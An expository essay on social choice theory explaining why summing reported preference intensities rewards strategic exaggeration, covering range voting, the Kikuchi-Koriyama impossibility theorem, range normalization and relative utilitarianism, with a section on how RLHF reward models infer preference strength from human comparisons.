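# Strategic exaggeration of preference strength when ratings are added up

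## Scores, utilities and the weight given to strong preferences

Strategic exaggeration means reporting a stronger preference than one has, in order to move a group's decision in one's favour. People can do this whenever a procedure counts how much they care as well as what they want. For example, a hiring committee may add up its members' marks out of ten, or an AI company may train a chatbot on thousands of people's ratings of its answers. A *rater* is anyone who supplies such scores, comparisons or votes, and the *intensity* of a rater's preference is how much they prefer one option to another.

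Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Kenneth Arrow, whose 1951 work gave the field its modern form, left out the intensity of preferences. He assumed that preferences only rank the options and that nobody can meaningfully compare the strength of one person's preference with another's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, this may be plausible for voting, where a ranking is often the most that voters can be expected to provide. Any method that takes intensity into account needs a way to measure it.

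### Order, gaps and the arbitrary scale of utility

*Ordinal* information gives only the order of a rater's options. *Cardinal* information also gives the relative sizes of the gaps between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the difference with a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. This ordinal ranking can be recorded as 1, 2 and 3 or equally well as 1, 2 and 300, so averages of such numbers carry no meaning. For example, two options numbered 2 and 4 average 3 and seem to beat a pair numbered 0 and 5, which averages 2.5. Renumbering the 5 as 10 leaves every ranking unchanged but raises the second pair's average to 5.

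One can learn the gaps by offering the traveller gambles. Suppose she can have either a guaranteed trip to Bangkok or a lottery ticket that sends her to Cardiff with probability *p* and otherwise to Amsterdam. If she finds the two equally good when *p* is 3/4, then Bangkok's utility is 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

Frank Ramsey proposed this method in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern built a theory on it in 1944. In their theory, utilities are numbers assigned to prizes so that a person picks the gamble with the highest *expected utility*, the average of the prizes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Such numbers exist for anyone whose preferences meet four conditions. First, she can compare any two gambles. Second, her preferences do not run in a circle. Third, for any prize she ranks between two others, some gamble between those two is exactly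 as good to her. Fourth, if she prefers one gamble to another, she still does when the same third gamble is mixed into both in the same proportion. People break these conditions in some laboratory experiments, so a utility function is an idealized description of a real person's choices.

Nothing in the traveller's choices made Amsterdam 0 and Cardiff 1. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would stand at 4, still three quarters of the way up, and the new numbers would predict the same choices. In general, if $u$ represents someone's choices among gambles, so does

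$$u' = a\,u + b$$

for any number $b$ and any positive number $a$. (Here $a$ is 4 and $b$ is 1.) Only the ratios between gaps survive every such change. On both scales, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff.

This freedom causes trouble only when a second person is involved. Another traveller might make exactly the same choices among gambles as the first, even though the first finds Amsterdam a torment and Cardiff a dream come true, while the second finds all three cities rather poor. Suppose that Ann's utilities for two options x and y are 5 and 2, and Bob's are 1 and 3. The totals are 6 for x and 5 for y, so x wins. Doubling Bob's numbers would not change any of his choices, but the totals would become 7 and 8, and y would win.

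Anyone who wants to add utilities must therefore first choose a common scale. Only the unit matters, because adding a constant to all of Bob's numbers raises every option's total by the same amount. One convention, range normalization, gives each person's worst option 0 and best option 1. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2018), in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, adopt it but concede that it is "arguably ad hoc". They note that where people can make payments, economists usually assume that everyone values the options in dollars, which supplies a common unit. The *social welfare* of an option is the sum or average of the raters' true utilities for it on the chosen scale.

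### A mild majority against one strong preference

Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory*, begin with a dinner party. Mr. and Mrs. Jones and Mr. and Mrs. Smith must settle on bridge, the movies, music on the radio or conversation. Three of them do not much care. Mr. Smith, who is tired and could not possibly keep his mind on bridge, cares a great deal. To put numbers on the case, suppose that the choice has come down to bridge or music, that the other three lean towards bridge, and that these are everyone's true utilities on a shared scale from 0 to 10:

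| | Bridge | Music |
|---|---|---|
| Mr. Jones | 6 | 5 |
| Mrs. Jones | 6 | 5 |
| Mrs. Smith | 6 | 5 |
| Mr. Smith | 1 | 9 |
| Total | 19 | 24 |

Bridge wins a majority vote by three to one. But with bridge, Mr. Smith would lose 8 points, while the other three would gain only 3 points between them.

Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey generalized this in 2010, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on social choice. They define a voter's stake as the utility difference between the outcome she wants and the one she does not. Majority rule maximizes total utility when all stakes are equal. When stakes differ, a weighted majority vote maximizes it, with each person's weight proportional to her stake. Here, that means eight votes for Mr. Smith and one for each of the others. The same problem arises on ballots with more than two options. In *Voting with Preference Intensities*,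 Kahng, Latifian and Shah (2023) studied rankings on which a voter can also mark that she likes a more than b, but b much more than c. They showed that traditional voting rules, which use only the ranking, can lose a significant amount of welfare.

Giving more weight to strong preferences conflicts with the principle that everyone's vote should count the same. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only rule that accepts every possible set of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds positively when voters change their minds. A rule that assigns Mr. Smith eight votes by name violates the equal treatment of voters. A procedure can restore equal treatment by letting every rater state her own intensity on the same terms, but each rater's weight then depends on what she reports.

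### Summing scores, sincerely or not

The simplest procedure of this sort asks each rater $i$ for a score $s_i(x)$ for every option $x$ and chooses the option with the highest total:

$$\text{winner} = \arg\max_x \sum_i s_i(x)$$

Voting theorists call it range voting. It is the plainest case of *cardinal aggregation*, which covers any rule whose result depends on the reported sizes of preferences. Under it, x beats y exactly when

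$$\sum_i \big[s_i(x) - s_i(y)\big] > 0,$$

so what a rater contributes to the contest between x and y is the gap she reports between them. Mrs. Jones could add 3 to both of her scores without any effect, whereas widening her gap from 1 point to 2 would double her weight.

A report is *sincere* when the scores match the rater's true utilities on the common scale, and *strategic* when she picks them for their effect on the result. If all raters are sincere, summing scores selects the option with the highest social welfare by construction. But Mr. Jones could get an evening of bridge by scoring bridge 10 and music 0, which would change the totals to 23 for bridge and 19 for music.

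A rater is *pivotal* if his or her report changes the result, given everyone else's reports. When all four guests are sincere, Mr. Smith is pivotal, because without his scores bridge would win by 18 to 15. Mr. Jones is not pivotal, because music wins with or without his sincere scores, but his exaggerated scores would make him pivotal.

A rule is *strategyproof* if no rater can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Write $f$ for the rule, $u_i$ for rater $i$'s true utilities and $s_{-i}$ for the reports of all the other raters. The requirement is that

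$$u_i\big(f(u_i, s_{-i})\big) \;\ge\; u_i\big(f(s_i, s_{-i})\big)$$

for every rater, every possible $u_i$, every alternative report $s_i$ and every $s_{-i}$. Where the rule involves a lottery, expected utility takes the place of utility, and Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen then speak of a rule that is truthful in expectation. A majority vote between two options meets the standard, since a vote for the option one likes less can only help that option. Range voting does not, and a single case like that of Mr. Jones is enough to prove it. The definition takes no account of how often such a chance comes up, or of whether a rater would notice it.

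### Reward models

A *reward model* is a model, usually a neural network, that developers train on human feedback to give an AI system's outputs a numerical score. In the standard procedure, which *Hidden Consensus* (2026) outlines, they collect people's comparisons between outputs, fit one reward model to the pooled judgments, and then train the AI system to produce outputs that score highly. The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters typically indicate only which of two answers they prefer, so developers have to extract numbers from ordinal data. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that treats each choice as partly random:

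$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

Here $r(y)$ is the reward of answer $y$. Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A reward difference of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Training searches for the rewards that make the raters' actual choices most probable under this formula.

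Bradley-Terry thus infers how strong a preference is from how consistently people choose, and consistency is a doubtful guide to strength. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with it, and sound medical advice to dangerous advice. The formula treats both improvements as equally large. Most datasets also compare any two answers only once, so they don't show how often people prefer one to the other. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that relies on ordinal comparisons alone can always find the most preferred model. In their illustration, one model is better by 0.2 on each of two prompts, while its rival is better by 100 on a third because it corrects a medical error. They consider only the developer's preference, but the arithmetic is the same as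 in the dinner party example, with prompts in place of guests.

Disagreement between raters adds a further difficulty. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that fitting one reward model to diverse people already aggregates their preferences, and does so opaquely. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) observes that most methods still assume a single underlying reward function and treat disagreement as noise, even though users' aims may really conflict. *Pluralistic reward learning* means learning rewards from people who disagree, in order to represent more than one set of preferences. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) divides existing methods into those that use information about the raters to learn a reward function for each group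 or person, and those that represent the reward of an answer as a distribution instead of one number.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) builds a separate reward function for each rater as a weighted mixture of a few components that all raters share, so a new rater needs only a new set of weights. The raters' choices still don't determine the unit of reward. A common extension of the Bradley-Terry formula multiplies the reward difference by a "rationality" parameter, to allow for people who choose more or less erratically. Choices alone can't distinguish a steady rater with mild preferences from an erratic rater with strong ones, so a developer who wants to add up their rewards again has to pick a common scale.

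Developers who want more direct evidence of preference strength can ask raters for numerical ratings, graded comparisons such as "slightly better" and "much better", or the amount they would pay for the better answer. They can also measure how long raters take to choose. Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 judgments of willingness to pay, though no money changed hands, and proposed dividing each rater's figures by their standard deviation to make them comparable across raters. A model they trained on these figures predicted held-out figures with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on the choices. The amounts therefore contain a consistent signal about strength that the choices lack, but this kind of test cannot show whether the amounts were honest.

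Response times, by contrast, take almost no extra effort to collect, as *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes, and people tend to choose faster when their preferences are stronger. But some people are quicker than others, and some texts take longer to read. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares times only within groups of similar choices, such as those made by one rater, and uses only their order within each group. In simulations with artificial response times, this method needed only 61% to 83% as much data as Bradley-Terry to reach the same accuracy.

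## Why adding up reported intensities rewards exaggeration

At the dinner party, Mr. Jones could turn an evening of music into an evening of bridge by claiming a gap of 10 points between them instead of 1. His case is not special. Anyone whose scores go into a total has the same reason to stretch them, provided that five things hold:

1. The rule adds up everyone's scores and picks the option with the highest total.
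2. Raters care only about which option wins, and do not mind misreporting to get it.
3. Nobody can check a score against the rater's true utility, and a large gap costs no more to report than a small one.
4. Raters know that a higher score helps an option to win.
5. Each rater sees some chance of being pivotal.

Most replies to the argument deny that real raters are so indifferent to honesty, so well informed or so influential.

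### An old complaint

Writers have discussed strategic voting since ancient times. Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2017) mention the Roman senator Pliny the Younger and the medieval philosopher Ramon Llull. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace made an early version of the complaint about score totals. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), he imagined giving each voter an urn with an endless supply of balls. For each candidate, the voter draws a number of balls proportional to the candidate's merit, and the assembly prefers the candidate with the most balls in total.

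This is effectively range voting. But Laplace's real ballots showed only the order of the candidates, so he averaged over all the numbers of balls that would fit a given order. The averages rise in equal steps, so a ballot can give 1 point to the last candidate, 2 to the one above and so on. Voting theorists call this the Borda count, after Jean-Charles de Borda, who had proposed the same kind of scoring in the eighteenth century. Laplace warned that voters with an interest in the result would sometimes rank their favourite's most dangerous rival last, which would help mediocre candidates. He reported that the societies that had adopted the method gave it up after trying it. With five candidates, moving the rival from second place to last widens the gap between favourite and rival from 1 point to 4, so the false ranking also exaggerates the voter's preference.

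When a colleague raised this objection, Borda replied that his scheme was "only intended for honest men", according to Macmillan's *The Manipulability of Voting Systems*. In the nineteenth century, Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) complained that voters tend to make an election "a game of skill".

Modern social choice theory did not at first address strategic misreporting. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), Arrow looked for a way to get from "known individual tastes" to a social decision, and voters whose tastes are known have no chance to misreport them. In *Utility, Strategy, and Social Decision Rules* (1960), Vickrey devoted a section to strategic misrepresentation, directly before one on welfare functions based on cardinal utility.

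In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, Gibbard (1973) proved that strategic voting is possible under every significant voting system that doesn't use chance. In *Voting Systems, Honest Preferences and Pareto Optimality*, Zeckhauser (1973) considered ballots on which voters report intensities, and compared voters with buyers. A buyer in a competitive market has no reason to disguise her preferences, because nobody else cares what they are, but voters have a reason to disguise theirs because they share one decision. Zeckhauser argued, largely informally, that no system of self-interested voting can guarantee a result that is both nondictatorial and efficient.

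### Outbidding without a ceiling

The incentive to exaggerate is easiest to see when scores have no upper limit. Suppose Carol prefers X to Y by 2 points and Dan prefers Y to X by 3. If both are honest, Y wins by a point. Carol can make X win by reporting a gap of 4, Dan can make Y win again by reporting 5, and Carol can respond with 6.

The bidding has no natural end. Suppose Carol reports a gap of $c$ and Dan reports a gap of $d$. If $c$ is larger, X wins, and Dan would gain by reporting any number above $c$. If $d$ is larger, Carol would gain in the same way. If the two are equal, whoever loses the tie-break, or would rather not risk a coin toss, gains by adding a point. So there is no *Nash equilibrium*, a set of reports that nobody would want to change on her own after seeing everyone else's. Adding more raters makes no difference, because anyone who dislikes the winner can report a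 gap larger than all the others combined. The reports can settle only if everybody wants the same option. If a deadline cuts the bidding short, the option backed by the larger number at that moment wins, and the true gaps of 2 and 3 do not affect the result.

Practical rules therefore set a highest and a lowest score. In *Utilitarian Collective Choice and Voting*, the economist Hillinger (2004) defends score ballots and calls it crucial that every voter's scale have the same limits, since this gives all voters equal power over the result. A highest score limits how far raters can exaggerate, but they still have a reason to exaggerate up to it.

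### Moving to the ends of a bounded scale

When options are scored from 0 to 10 and the highest total wins, a rater never does worse by giving her favourite 10 and her least-liked option 0. Raising her favourite's score to 10 increases its total and changes no other total, so either the winner stays the same or her favourite becomes the winner. Lowering her least-liked option's score to 0 can change the result only if that option was going to win, and any option that then replaces it is one she likes at least as much.

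A rater can make either change without knowing anything about the other ballots, which makes exaggeration easier than many voting tactics. In an ordinary election with one vote each, for example, a voter who abandons her favourite for a candidate with a better chance of winning has to guess who has a better chance. The only difficult question for the exaggerating rater is how to score the options between her best and her worst.

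With two options there is nothing in between, and the advantage of exaggerating has a simple formula. Let $g$ be the rater's true gap in favour of X, $r$ the gap she reports, and $D$ the lead that the other raters' scores give to Y. X wins if $r$ is greater than $D$, so her expected utility is

$$u(Y) + g \cdot \Pr(D < r)$$

A larger $r$ can only raise the probability, so her best report is the largest gap the scale allows. The size of $g$ affects how much she stands to gain but not which report is best. A rater who prefers X by a tenth of a point should therefore submit the same ballot as one who prefers it by 10 points. If everyone reports the largest gap, the totals depend only on how many people prefer each option, and range voting becomes majority rule. At the dinner party, three people would give bridge 10 and music 0, one would give bridge 0 and music 10, and bridge would win by 30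 points to 10.

### Kikuchi and Koriyama's theorem

Kikuchi and Koriyama (2023) proved in *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* that, under quite general conditions, no rule can both get people to report their intensities honestly and make good use of those reports.

In their model, two or more people choose among two or more options. Each person's utility for each option is a random number from 0 to 1 that only that person knows. People's utilities may be correlated in any way, as when two voters usually agree, but every combination of utilities must be possible and no single value may have a positive probability. People cannot pay each other. A rule takes everyone's reported utilities and returns a winner or a lottery over the options.

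Kikuchi and Koriyama ask two things of such a rule:

- *Ex ante Pareto efficiency*: no other rule would give somebody a higher expected utility and nobody a lower one, when one calculates before anyone's utilities are known.
- *Bayesian incentive compatibility*: if everyone else reports honestly, an honest report gives each person the highest expected utility, given what her own utilities tell her about other people's.

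The second demand is weaker than strategyproofness, because honesty has to be each person's best strategy only on average and only when the others are honest too. Even so, a rule meets both demands if and only if it is dictatorial, meaning that one particular person always gets her favourite option.

The proof begins by showing that the efficient rules are all weighted versions of summing scores. Such a rule gives each person $i$ a fixed weight $\lambda_i$, with weights that add up to 1, and chooses

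$$\arg\max_x \sum_i \lambda_i\, u_i(x)$$

We can explain this geometrically by representing each rule as a point whose coordinates are the expected utilities it gives each person. Because rules may use lotteries, a mixture of any two rules is also a rule, so the points fill a shape without dents or holes. Every efficient rule lies on the outer edge of this shape and maximizes some weighted sum of people's expected utilities. Conversely, because ties almost never happen, each set of weights has a single maximizing point, and no other rule can improve on it for one person without harming another.

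Kikuchi and Koriyama next prove a lemma about *extremization*, which means changing the score of one's best option to 1 and of one's worst to 0 while leaving the other scores alone. If a weighted rule is not dictatorial, at least two people have positive weight, so at least one of them has a positive weight of no more than one half. Extremizing a report never hurts a person with such a weight, whatever the others report. If the others are honest, it strictly raises her expected utility unless her report was already extreme.

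The limit of one half matters because it ensures that reporting a wider gap could change the result. Suppose her weight is 0.4. She can add at most 0.4 to X's lead over Y, while the others can add up to 0.6 to Y's lead. However wide a gap she reports, some possible set of opposing reports would narrowly beat it but lose to a slightly wider one. With a weight of 0.7, in contrast, a reported gap of one half already contributes 0.35, and the others can add no more than 0.3 against it, so she would gain nothing by widening the gap. But someone else must then hold part of the remaining 0.3, and that person does have a reason to exaggerate.

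The theorem follows because a person's true utilities almost never run exactly from 0 to 1, so honest reports nearly always leave room for extremizing. If everyone else is honest, a person with a positive weight of at most one half gains by extremizing, so universal honesty is not an equilibrium. Dictatorship avoids this problem because the dictator gets her favourite by naming it, and no one else's report has any effect.

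Earlier proofs of similar results needed stronger assumptions, for instance that a person can't infer anything about other people's preferences from her own. Kikuchi and Koriyama don't need this assumption, which matters because voters' preferences are often correlated. They do assume that some people have more at stake than others on the common scale. Under range normalization, by contrast, honest reports already use both ends of the scale, so voters can manipulate only their ratings of the options in between. Kikuchi and Koriyama also don't estimate how much welfare would be lost under the best truthful rule.

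### A dilemma for three raters

Exaggerating can benefit each rater individually but leave all of them worse off when everyone does it. Suppose three raters score a series of proposals from -5 to +5 and adopt a proposal if its scores add up to more than zero. Each proposal is worth +5 to one rater, chosen at random for each proposal, and -1 to each of the other two. Rejecting it is worth 0 to everyone.

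If all three raters are honest, the scores add up to 5 - 1 - 1 = 3 and the proposal passes. A rater gets +5 a third of the time and -1 the rest, so she gains 1 point per proposal on average. But one of the opponents can report -5 instead of -1. The total then falls to -1 and the proposal fails, so she avoids losing 1 point while the supporter misses out on 5. The supporter can't exaggerate in response, because +5 is already the highest score.

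If a rater makes a habit of reporting -5 whenever she is against a proposal, her average result depends on what the other two do:

| The other two raters | Average if she is honest | Average if she exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 1 | 5/3 |
| One honest, one exaggerating | -1/3 | 0 |
| Both exaggerating | 0 | 0 |

A lone exaggerator does best, since her own proposals pass and she blocks everyone else's. Exaggerating is never worse for a person than honesty, and it is better unless both of the others already exaggerate. Yet if all three exaggerate, no proposal passes, and each of them loses the 1 point per proposal that honesty would have brought. A simple majority vote would also reject every proposal, two to one. All three would agree to be honest before chance picks the beneficiary, but afterwards the two who weren't picked would gain by breaking the agreement.

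### When one report hardly counts

Perhaps the most natural reply to the argument is that a single report almost never changes the result of a national election, though it often does in a committee of three. Suppose a voter who widens her reported gap from 2 points to 10 has a one-in-a-million chance of changing the result. If victory for her side is worth 2 points to her, her expected gain from exaggerating is two millionths of a point.

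The reward for exaggerating is only two millionths of a point, but under the five assumptions an honest ballot has no advantage to offset it, so the extreme ballot is still best. Having little influence therefore keeps voters honest only if something else also discourages exaggeration. A slight dislike of misreporting would be enough, as would the effort of thinking about tactics.

Voters may also care about more than their own two points. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan argue that concern for other people can make it rational to vote even in a large election. A bigger electorate makes a decisive vote less likely, but it also means more people benefit if the better side wins. The same reasoning could lead a voter to exaggerate if she is convinced, regardless of how others vote, that her candidate would be better for the whole country.

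The argument that one voter has too little influence to bother exaggerating is much weaker for organized groups. Suppose that 1,000 supporters of a candidate each have a true gap of 2 points over the main rival, and that their party persuades all of them to report a gap of 10. They add 8,000 points to the candidate's lead and count for as much as 5,000 honest supporters. The group may change the result even if no member could do so alone. The party also doesn't need to check that its members comply. Some coordinated tactics require people to abandon a candidate they like, but here each member would submit the same extreme ballot in her own interest if she thought about it.

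Researchers reach different conclusions depending on whether they study small-scale or coordinated strategy. Saari (1990), in *Susceptibility to manipulation*, asked which rules that give points for rank best resist small-scale manipulation, and noted that the answers differed radically from those of two researchers who had studied coordinated attempts. Green-Armytage (2013), in *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, simulated elections under eight rules and estimated how often sincere voting is a *core equilibrium*, in which no group of voters could all gain by changing their ballots together. Range voting was among the four most vulnerable rules. The least vulnerable was the Hare rule, which eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-choice votes, round by round, until one has a majority. These simulations measure how often a group could gain by voting strategically, not how often a real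 group would notice the opportunity or how much harm would follow.

Groups can face the same dilemma as the three raters. In earlier work, Kikuchi and Koriyama studied groups, such as states or parties, that decide between two options by weighted voting. Each group chooses how to divide its weight between the options based on its members' views. Whatever the others do, each group does best by putting all its weight behind one option. But when every group does this, they all end up worse off than they could have been if they had divided their weight differently.

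### Honesty, ignorance and Hillinger's defence

Some people put honesty before influence. *Range voting "Encourages honesty"?*, written by supporters of range voting, concedes that dishonest ballots can help voters under that system, as under almost all others, but points to the American presidential election of 2000. According to polls, about 10% of the voters who thought Ralph Nader the best candidate voted for him, although he had no real chance of winning. But about 90% voted for someone else, even though they had to rank that candidate above their favourite to do so. A voter with a score ballot can exaggerate without putting anyone above her favourite, so many people who would refuse to vote against their favourite might still be comfortable exaggerating.

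An honest score is also hard to define, because the unit of utility is arbitrary. When only two options are on the ballot, 10 and 0 fit Mr. Jones's preferences as well as 6 and 5 do, unless he knows and accepts the scale everyone else is using. A norm of honesty therefore does little to constrain such scores. If only some raters obey the norm, the honest ones are worse off. In the three-rater example, a lone exaggerator averages 5/3 of a point, and each of the two honest raters loses a third of a point.

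A rater who has no idea how her scores will be used has no particular reason to exaggerate them. But she has one once she suspects that higher scores help an option win, even if she doesn't know the formula, the other raters' opinions or the likely winner. A campaign can tell her in one sentence anything else she needs to know.

Hillinger accepts that voters can behave strategically but thinks theorists have misjudged how. The usual analysis treats voters as players in a game who work out their chances of casting the decisive vote, which he finds implausible for general elections. He assumes instead that voters like to cast a sincere ballot and to have voted for the winner, but will never raise the score of a candidate they most dislike. His preferred ballot allows only the scores -1, 0 and +1. On these assumptions, a voter has no reason to lower a +1 or raise a -1. At worst, she will raise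 a 0 to +1 for a candidate who looks likely to win, which Hillinger considers a mild distortion.

Hillinger's conclusion depends a good deal on the ballot, which has only three scores. He assumes that these are enough to express a voter's preferences exactly, so that a lukewarm supporter and a passionate one both honestly mark +1. Exaggeration does little damage there because the ballot records so little about intensity. On a scale from -10 to +10, the lukewarm supporter would have to give up influence to stay sincere. For votes between two options, Hillinger concedes that the temptation to use the full scale is "too great", and he says this is why such votes everywhere use only two scores. His defence therefore does not apply to the dinner party or the three raters.

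Hillinger's argument is stronger when he compares score ballots with the alternatives. Gibbard's theorem implies that every voting rule of practical interest is open to strategic voting unless it relies on chance, so the question is which kind of misreporting does least harm. When each voter has a single vote, a supporter of a weak candidate who switches to a stronger one gives her favourite no more support than the candidate she detests. *The Case for Utilitarian Voting* (Hillinger 2005) argues that a score ballot gives her no such reason to reverse her preferences, since she can raise the stronger candidate's score without lowering her favourite's. It also cites an exit poll with a scale from 0 to 100, in which only a minority of respondents used the full range, but scores in an exit poll don't affect the election result. A year earlier, Hillinger had proposed a better test, which was to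 ask voters on their way to or from the polls for both their sincere scores and the ballot they would actually cast under each rule.

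## Rescaling everyone to the same range, and the pull toward extreme answers

When raters gain by stretching their scores, whoever adds up the scores can undo the stretching first. *Range normalization* moves each rater's lowest score to 0 and her highest to 1, and keeps the others in proportion. If a rater gives option x the score $s(x)$, its rescaled score is

$$\hat s(x) = \frac{s(x) - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

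where $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are her own lowest and highest scores. A rater who scores three options 2, 5 and 8 ends up with 0, 0.5 and 1. If she multiplies everything by ten and reports 20, 50 and 80, she still ends up with 0, 0.5 and 1. In general, suppose she replaces every score $s$ with $as + b$, where $a$ is positive. Then

$$\frac{(a\,s(x) + b) - (a\,s_{\min} + b)}{(a\,s_{\max} + b) - (a\,s_{\min} + b)} = \frac{a\,\big(s(x) - s_{\min}\big)}{a\,\big(s_{\max} - s_{\min}\big)} = \hat s(x)$$

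Subtraction removes $b$ and division removes $a$. A person's choices among gambles don't determine either number, so the formula also fixes the arbitrary part of her utility scale.

Rescaling removes Carol and Dan's reason to report ever larger gaps between X and Y, because any gap either of them reports becomes 1. Voters also gain nothing by moving their favourite to the top of the scale and their least-liked option to the bottom, since rescaling does this to every ballot. Menton (2018) proposes such a voting rule in *Normalized Range Voting Broadly Resists Control*. A ballot with the same score for every option has no range to rescale, so Menton leaves it out of the count.

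Rescaling can make a rater's influence jump sharply after a small change in her scores. A rater who scores three options 5, 5 and 5 has no influence. If she comes to like the third option slightly more and scores it 6, rescaling turns her ballot into 0, 0 and 1 and gives her as much influence as someone who sincerely reported 0, 0 and 10.

### The case for giving everyone the same range

The principled version of this procedure is *relative utilitarianism*, which rescales everyone's true von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities to run from 0 to 1 and picks the option with the highest sum. Dhillon and Mertens (1999) showed in *Relative Utilitarianism* that it is the only rule that satisfies certain weakened versions of Arrow's conditions.

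Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give a simpler derivation that starts from a theorem the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose a social planner and every member of a society choose among gambles in the way von Neumann and Morgenstern described, and the planner is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. Harsanyi proved that the planner must then maximize a weighted sum of the members' utilities. But his theorem does not determine the weights, so a planner could give little weight to people whose tastes she considers bad, or extra weight to people whose tastes are unusual.

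Börgers and Choo close these gaps one at a time. They describe the planner's weights by the trades she would accept, for example how much of Ann's chance of getting her best outcome instead of her worst the planner would give up to raise Bob's chance by one percentage point. They then add three conditions to the requirement that the planner respect unanimous preferences:

- *Separability*: the trade between Ann and Bob depends only on Ann's and Bob's preferences. This rules out extra weight for people who differ from the majority.
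- *Invariance*: the trade stays the same when people change their minds only about redundant options, meaning options that everyone considers equivalent to some lottery over the rest. Given a rich enough set of possible preferences, this rules out a penalty for bad taste.
- *Anonymity*: the planner treats everyone alike, so all the weights are equal.

Relative utilitarianism is the only rule left. The proof requires at least three people and more than six times as many options as people, so it applies more naturally to choosing a tax code than to choosing a chairman. It also excludes some combinations of preferences, and Börgers and Choo leave open whether a natural version of the result covers every combination.

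None of this shows that people have equally much at stake. Relative utilitarianism gives equal weight to the two travellers who made the same choices among gambles, although one felt far more strongly than the other. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, say that this is a moral judgment. They measure the strength of a person's preference by how much probability she would shift from her best outcome to her worst to get her way. For the traveller who places Bangkok three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff, the preference for Cardiff over Bangkok has a strength of one quarter. Their central condition is that if two people disagree with equal strength and nobody else cares, society should be indifferent. They acknowledge that this treats people as having the same capacity for well-being even if their capacities differ.

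Pivato (2007), in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, says that relative utilitarianism avoids comparing people's utilities by "effectively legislating" that everyone's endpoints are morally equivalent. (In Pivato's setting, people bargain over a deal, so the lower endpoint is what each has without one.) Pivato also argues from self-interest. Someone who must choose one rule for a long series of future bargains, and is equally likely to play any part in each, would most like to add up true utilities on a common scale. But if she has to choose a rule that nobody can affect by rescaling, relative utilitarianism gives her the highest expected utility for a certain class of random bargaining problems. Over many decisions, then, it may matter less that the rule sometimes gives a mild preference too much weight, but this argument doesn't apply to a one-off decision.

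### Two options, and the difference a third one makes

With only two options, every rater who has a preference gives 1 to one option and 0 to the other. Rescaling therefore turns the sum of scores into a majority vote, even if everyone is honest. Raters can't exaggerate how strongly they prefer an option, because rescaling discards that information. In the contest between bridge and music, Mr. Jones's ratings of 6 and 5 become 1 and 0, and Mr. Smith's ratings of 1 and 9 become 0 and 1. Bridge wins by 3 to 1, although music has the higher total on the shared scale.

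A third option restores some of the information. Suppose that the two couples also consider going to the movies, which Mr. Smith rates at 3 and each of the others at 2. Rescaling each person's whole set of scores gives:

| | Bridge | Music | Movies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. Jones | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Mrs. Jones | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Mrs. Smith | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Mr. Smith | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Total | 3 | 3.25 | 0.25 |

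Music now wins. With the movies included, three of the guests prefer bridge to music by only a small margin compared with their preference for music over the movies. If the host instead asked about two options at a time and rescaled each pair of answers separately, bridge would beat music by 3 to 1, however many pairs she asked about. Rescaling pairs separately can also produce a cycle. If three raters rank the options XYZ, YZX and ZXY, then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two to one. Rescaling each rater's whole set of answers avoids such cycles because each option has a single total.

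But the result now depends on an option that nobody is going to choose. If the three mild bridge players rated the movies at 4 instead of 2, their rescaled score for music would fall from 0.75 to 0.5. Music's total would be 2.5 and bridge would win, although nobody had changed their opinion of bridge or music.

Menton gives a starker example, with 15 voters who score three candidates from 0 to 2:

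| Candidate | Score from each of 7 voters | Score from each of 4 voters | Score from each of the last 4 voters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| b | 0 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 |

Every ballot already runs from 0 to 2, so rescaling changes nothing and candidate a wins. Suppose c, who is in last place, withdraws. The last four voters' remaining scores are 0 for a and 1 for b, which rescaling changes to 0 and 2. This raises b's total to 16, and b wins.

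The rule thus violates Arrow's condition of *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which requires the group's ranking of two options to depend only on how its members compare those two. Dhillon and Mertens accept the violation as unavoidable. Their abstract opens with a quoted passage about person A, who prefers x to y, and person B, who prefers y to x. They agree with the passage that judging which preference is stronger requires knowing how A and B also compare x and y with other options. Börgers and Choo add that replacing their invariance condition with Arrow's condition gives a version of Arrow's impossibility theorem, so a different way of rescaling wouldn't help.

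Range voting without rescaling formally satisfies Arrow's condition, because c's withdrawal doesn't change the scores for a and b if the four voters keep their ballots the same. But with c gone, they have an obvious reason to raise b from 1 to 2, and if they do, b wins without rescaling too.

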